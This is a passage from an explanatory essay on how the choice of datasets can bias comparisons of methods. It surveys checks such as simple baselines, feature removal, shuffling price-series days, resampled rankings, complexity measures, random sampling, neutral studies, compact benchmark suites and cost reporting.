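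*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) provided the early model for this check. Holte's program 1R classifies examples by a single attribute, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. He compared it on 16 datasets with C4, a leading program that builds decision trees from many attributes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the datasets.

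| Dataset | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Heart disease | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Mushrooms | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 67.6 | 99.2 |

Leaving out soybean and chess, 1R trailed C4 by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Researchers kept using such datasets. Macià Antolínez (2011), in *Data complexity in supervised learning*, surveyed 215 classification papers from 2008 to 2010 and found that iris was the most popular dataset. Holte suggested that new methods should have to beat 1R, not just a baseline that always guesses the most common class. This adds almost no computation, since 1R needs only a quick pass through the data.

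A crude rule's success doesn't prove that a dataset is unrepresentative, because many real problems may be easy. Holte examined how the 16 datasets were made and judged that nine were, or very probably were, typical of practical problems.

The check can also miss a dataset that favours a method. A chess expert designed the attributes of the chess dataset specifically for ID3, the forerunner of C4. Yet 1R trailed C4 by more on this dataset than on any other, so a researcher relying on 1R alone would have had no warning about the dataset most clearly built to suit decision trees.

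### Destroying the suspected feature

A more direct check is to remove the suspected feature, leave the rest of the data alone and rerun the methods. If a method's lead disappears, it depended on that feature. Kůdela did this for optimisation algorithms by moving the minima of the test functions. Holte's datasets allow a similar comparison because they include two versions of some congressional voting records, one without the most informative attribute. Removing that attribute lowered 1R's accuracy from 95.2% to 86.8% and C4's from 95.6% to 89.4%. C4's lead grew from 0.4 to 2.6 points, which means the attribute had hidden most of the difference between the programs.

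Researchers can shuffle the days of a price series by putting the rows of the published files in random order and keeping each row intact. Every stock still has the same set of daily returns and the same final value, and stocks that moved together on a given day still do. But one day's returns no longer help predict the next day's.

Suppose one stock alternately doubles and halves in price for 200 days while another stays at the same price. A simple reversal rule puts all the money in the first stock after it has fallen, and otherwise in the second.

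| Strategy | Final wealth, original order | Final wealth, shuffled days |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 1 | 1 |
| Rebalanced daily to equal shares | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Reversal rule | 6 × 10²⁹ | Typically around 1 |

Shuffling the days doesn't change the final wealth from buy-and-hold or daily rebalancing, since neither depends on their order. The reversal rule loses its profit because, after a fall, the stock is now about as likely to fall again as to rise. The rule's final wealth varies a lot between shuffles, and in about a third of them it is less than 0.01 or more than 190. Researchers should therefore repeat the shuffle many times, which takes little computing.

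On NYSE(O), shuffling should have a similar effect on SMR. After shuffling, SMR's typical final wealth would be close to a weighted geometric average of the stocks' growth factors, with the most weight on stocks that were often the day's worst. Two of the most volatile stocks, Kin Ark and Iroquois, grew by factors of 4.1 and 8.9, so SMR would probably turn one unit into something like 10 instead of 4.39 × 10¹⁵. Even if SMR's daily return typically differed from the average stock's by five percentage points, the original result would be about nine standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

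This check can't identify the cause of the profit. Real price reversals, bid-ask bounce and differences in closing times all depend on the order of the days, so shuffling removes them all. The check also can't show whether other markets have the same pattern. For SMR it would only confirm an assumption already explicit in the rule, so it is more useful for a method whose source of profit is unclear, such as a neural network that trades. Shuffling blocks of 20 days instead of single days would narrow down the source, because it preserves most short-term patterns and destroys longer ones.

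In other fields, it can be hard to remove a feature without changing anything else. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is easy, but rewording the question may also make it harder to answer.

### Recomputing the ranking on many subsets

If a paper publishes every method's score on every dataset, anyone can draw many random subsets of the datasets, rank the methods on each subset, and count how often each method comes first. If the winner changes often, the ranking depends heavily on the choice of datasets. This check requires no new experiments, so journals could reasonably ask for it in every comparison.

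Gusev and Zaytsev estimated the reliability of their results with 200 random pools, each containing 80% of the datasets. These pools overlap so much that a method's average score varies only half as much between them as it would between new collections of the full size. The bootstrap, which draws datasets with replacement, avoids underestimating this variation. Related datasets, such as the overlapping DJIA and SP500 series, should also be included or excluded together.

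Subsets of a biased collection tend to share its bias, so testing on them may not reveal it. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, PAMR beat the online Newton step on four of the six standard price series. PAMR therefore wins on at least two series in 16 of the 20 possible sets of three. This makes its lead look fairly secure, but the online Newton step beat it on all three later series. Outside data can reveal such a bias. So can testing two methods with each other's study designs, as Nießl and colleagues did for methods in biology.

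### Measuring what the datasets are like

Macià Antolínez showed that the visible properties of datasets are a poor guide to which methods they favour. She turned 88 public datasets into 308 two-class problems and tested three standard classifiers on them. She then used the results to build three collections of 20 problems, each chosen to favour a different classifier. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

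| Problems | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection 1 | 1.35 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| Collection 2 | 2.33 | 1.30 | 2.38 |
| Collection 3 | 2.33 | 2.35 | 1.33 |
| All 308 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 2.02 |

In each collection, the winner's lead was statistically significant. Yet all three covered a wide range of dataset sizes and numbers of attributes, which is what researchers usually mean by "diverse" datasets.

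Less obvious properties separated the collections better. Two of these were the estimated number of examples near the boundary between the classes and the share of examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to the other class. Both were lowest in the collection that favoured nearest neighbours and highest in the one that favoured the support vector machine. *Learner excellence biased by data set selection* (Macià, Bernadó-Mansilla and colleagues, 2013) recommends such measures for designing experiments and explaining their results.

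Researchers can check a suite by calculating these measures for every dataset in it, plotting the datasets and looking for empty regions. Portfolio selection researchers could have done this with Xie and colleagues' measure of how much of a predicted lead materialised. The measure is at least 0.04 on all six standard series but about zero or negative on the three later ones, so the standard suite has no datasets in the region where the later ones fall.

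The check works only if researchers measure the right property, and general-purpose measures still predict poorly which method will do best. Macià Antolínez trained decision trees to predict from such measures whether a classifier would be the best of the three on a problem. The trees were right 82% of the time for nearest neighbours and 79% for random forests, which she calls moderate to high reliability. But the counts in her published trees imply that always answering "no" would have been right 78% and 76% of the time. The nearest-neighbour measure is also partly circular, because it is the error rate of a simple version of one of the competing classifiers.

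Gaps are also hard to fill. *Towards UCI+* proposes a repository with a representative sample of real problems, measured in this way and supplemented with artificial ones. Macià Antolínez used an evolutionary algorithm to generate artificial datasets for regions that public datasets leave empty. But a region may be empty because real problems rarely fall there, and a suite that covers every region equally would then give rare problems too much weight.

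### Sampling from a declared population

To sample datasets fairly, researchers must define the population they are sampling from. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* recommends choosing datasets by standard sampling methods from a set that represents the domain of interest. A portfolio researcher might define the population as all groups of 36 stocks listed in New York in 1962, including those of companies that later failed, then draw groups at random and report every result.

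Sampling datasets at random makes good and bad matches between datasets and methods roughly cancel out, although any single dataset may still favour one method. If the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of seven percentage points across datasets, as it can in medical classification, the average gap over ten random datasets has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Halving that to 1.1 points takes 40 datasets, but *A Plea* notes that comparison studies often include no more than 10 to 15.

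The list researchers sample from also has to match the population. Moon and colleagues used a list of 2018 index members, which does not match the stocks available to an investor in 2000. The problem is worse for general AI models, because there is no complete list of the tasks people give them.

Common practice has been far from this ideal. In Macià Antolínez's survey, papers that used the popular UC Irvine repository took eight datasets from it on average, usually without a clear reason for the choice. One paper explained that it had used "the first four data sets that represented standard regression problems".

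### Fixing the datasets before seeing results

Publishing a dated list of datasets before running any experiments takes almost no effort, and it stops researchers from dropping datasets on which their method does badly. In the earlier model, this would remove the whole advantage of reporting only the most favourable datasets. It helps less with famous datasets, because researchers already know which methods do well on them. For example, anyone who has read the portfolio literature knows that buying losers does well on NYSE(O).

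A list of datasets fixed in advance also can't prevent selection between research teams. *A Plea* describes a hypothetical case in which ten teams have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method until it does well on its data. Readers see two successes and no failures. Committing to datasets in advance would not prevent the ninth team's result, which was honest. To prevent this selection, journals would have to accept studies before anyone knows the results.

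### Comparisons by people with no method to promote

According to *A Plea*, a comparison study is neutral if its main purpose is the comparison itself, its authors are reasonably impartial, and they choose the methods, datasets and scoring criteria rationally. Someone who published a competing method six months ago is less suitable to run one than someone who has used several of the methods in practice.

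The published version of *A Plea* surveyed 55 papers on classification. All 43 that introduced a new method presented it as a winner, though sometimes only in the sense that it performed about as well as its rivals. Of the 12 that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner. This contrast may partly reflect what journals accept, since a comparison without a winner is easier to publish than a new method that loses. The survey by Buchka and colleagues is stronger evidence because it compared results for the same pairs of methods in introductory papers and in neutral ones.

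Neutral authors can still make mistakes. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2014 comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets, which found random forests most likely to be the best. Two years later, other researchers found a problem in its evaluation procedure and overturned the conclusion. Neutral authors who use a field's standard datasets also inherit any bias in them. Neutral comparisons mainly take researchers' time, for which they get little credit because many journals prefer new methods.

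### Hidden and renewed tests

Organisers can keep test data secret or replace them regularly, as date-split benchmarks do. This reduces the dataset's fit to particular methods only if organisers also change how they build the test. Replacing the data also makes scores from different years hard to compare, so organisers need to rerun some older systems on each new version.

### Small suites that preserve the full ranking

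Running every method on a large collection takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for a few datasets that give nearly the same ranking. Gusev and Zaytsev came close to the full ranking in time series classification with only five datasets, chosen by farthest-first selection. This strategy describes each dataset by a list of numbers, starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least like any already chosen. It does not use the methods' scores, so nobody can use those scores to steer the selection towards a favoured method.

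This works only if the numbers reflect what makes methods perform differently. Gusev and Zaytsev tested this with artificial data for 35 models. With informative descriptions, the average error in a model's rank was 2.1 places under random selection and 1.1 under farthest-first selection. When they hid the informative part in noise, farthest-first selection reduced the error only from 2.2 to 2.1.

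A suite that preserves the overall ranking may also fail to keep the best model first. For models that turn text into numbers, farthest-first selection reproduced the full ranking better than random selection, but it was worse at keeping the best model in first place, with a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.44 compared with 0.64.

A more basic limit is that the small suite is chosen to reproduce the ranking on the full collection, so even a perfect one keeps that collection's bias. Gusev and Zaytsev explicitly leave the wider population of datasets out of scope. If researchers shortened the set of six standard price series in this way, a successful selection would still rank PAMR above the online Newton step.

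Ye and colleagues selected two suites of 45 datasets each from a collection of more than 300. On the first suite, the ranking of 32 methods matches their ranking across the whole collection. The second contains datasets that favour either neural networks or methods based on decision trees, so researchers can see which kind of dataset a new method does well on. But both selections rely on the results of existing methods, so they may suit a new kind of method less well.

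Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose different questions for each language model, giving harder ones to stronger models. They use the results of 102 earlier models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They then check whether a model's result predicts its rank on a second benchmark meant to test the same ability, which is harder than reproducing the original ranking. With ten questions per benchmark, the predicted ranks were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing questions.

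The approach favours questions that separate models along a single scale of ability. This helps exclude wrongly labelled questions, but it could also exclude valid ones that test a different skill.

### Charging real costs

A benchmark that ignores costs favours methods that would incur high ones. The basic portfolio model, for example, treated trading as free and so favoured methods that trade heavily. Computing time plays a similar role in machine learning. *A Plea* compares it to the cost of a medical treatment and recommends taking it into account. Ye and colleagues report training time and model size alongside accuracy.

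Costs can change which method is worth using even if the accuracy ranking stays the same. In Holte's results on the heart disease data, C4 used an average of 2.7 attributes per patient and was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than 1R, which used one. If each attribute required a separate medical test, few hospitals would pay for the extra tests.

Costs are easy to report, but including them in the score requires a price, and prices change, as trading costs did over the decades that the price series cover. A fixed time limit can also introduce bias. Ye and colleagues suspect that strict limits in an earlier comparison on 176 datasets kept some neural networks from reaching their best performance. Publishing accuracy and cost separately avoids this problem, because readers can apply their own prices.
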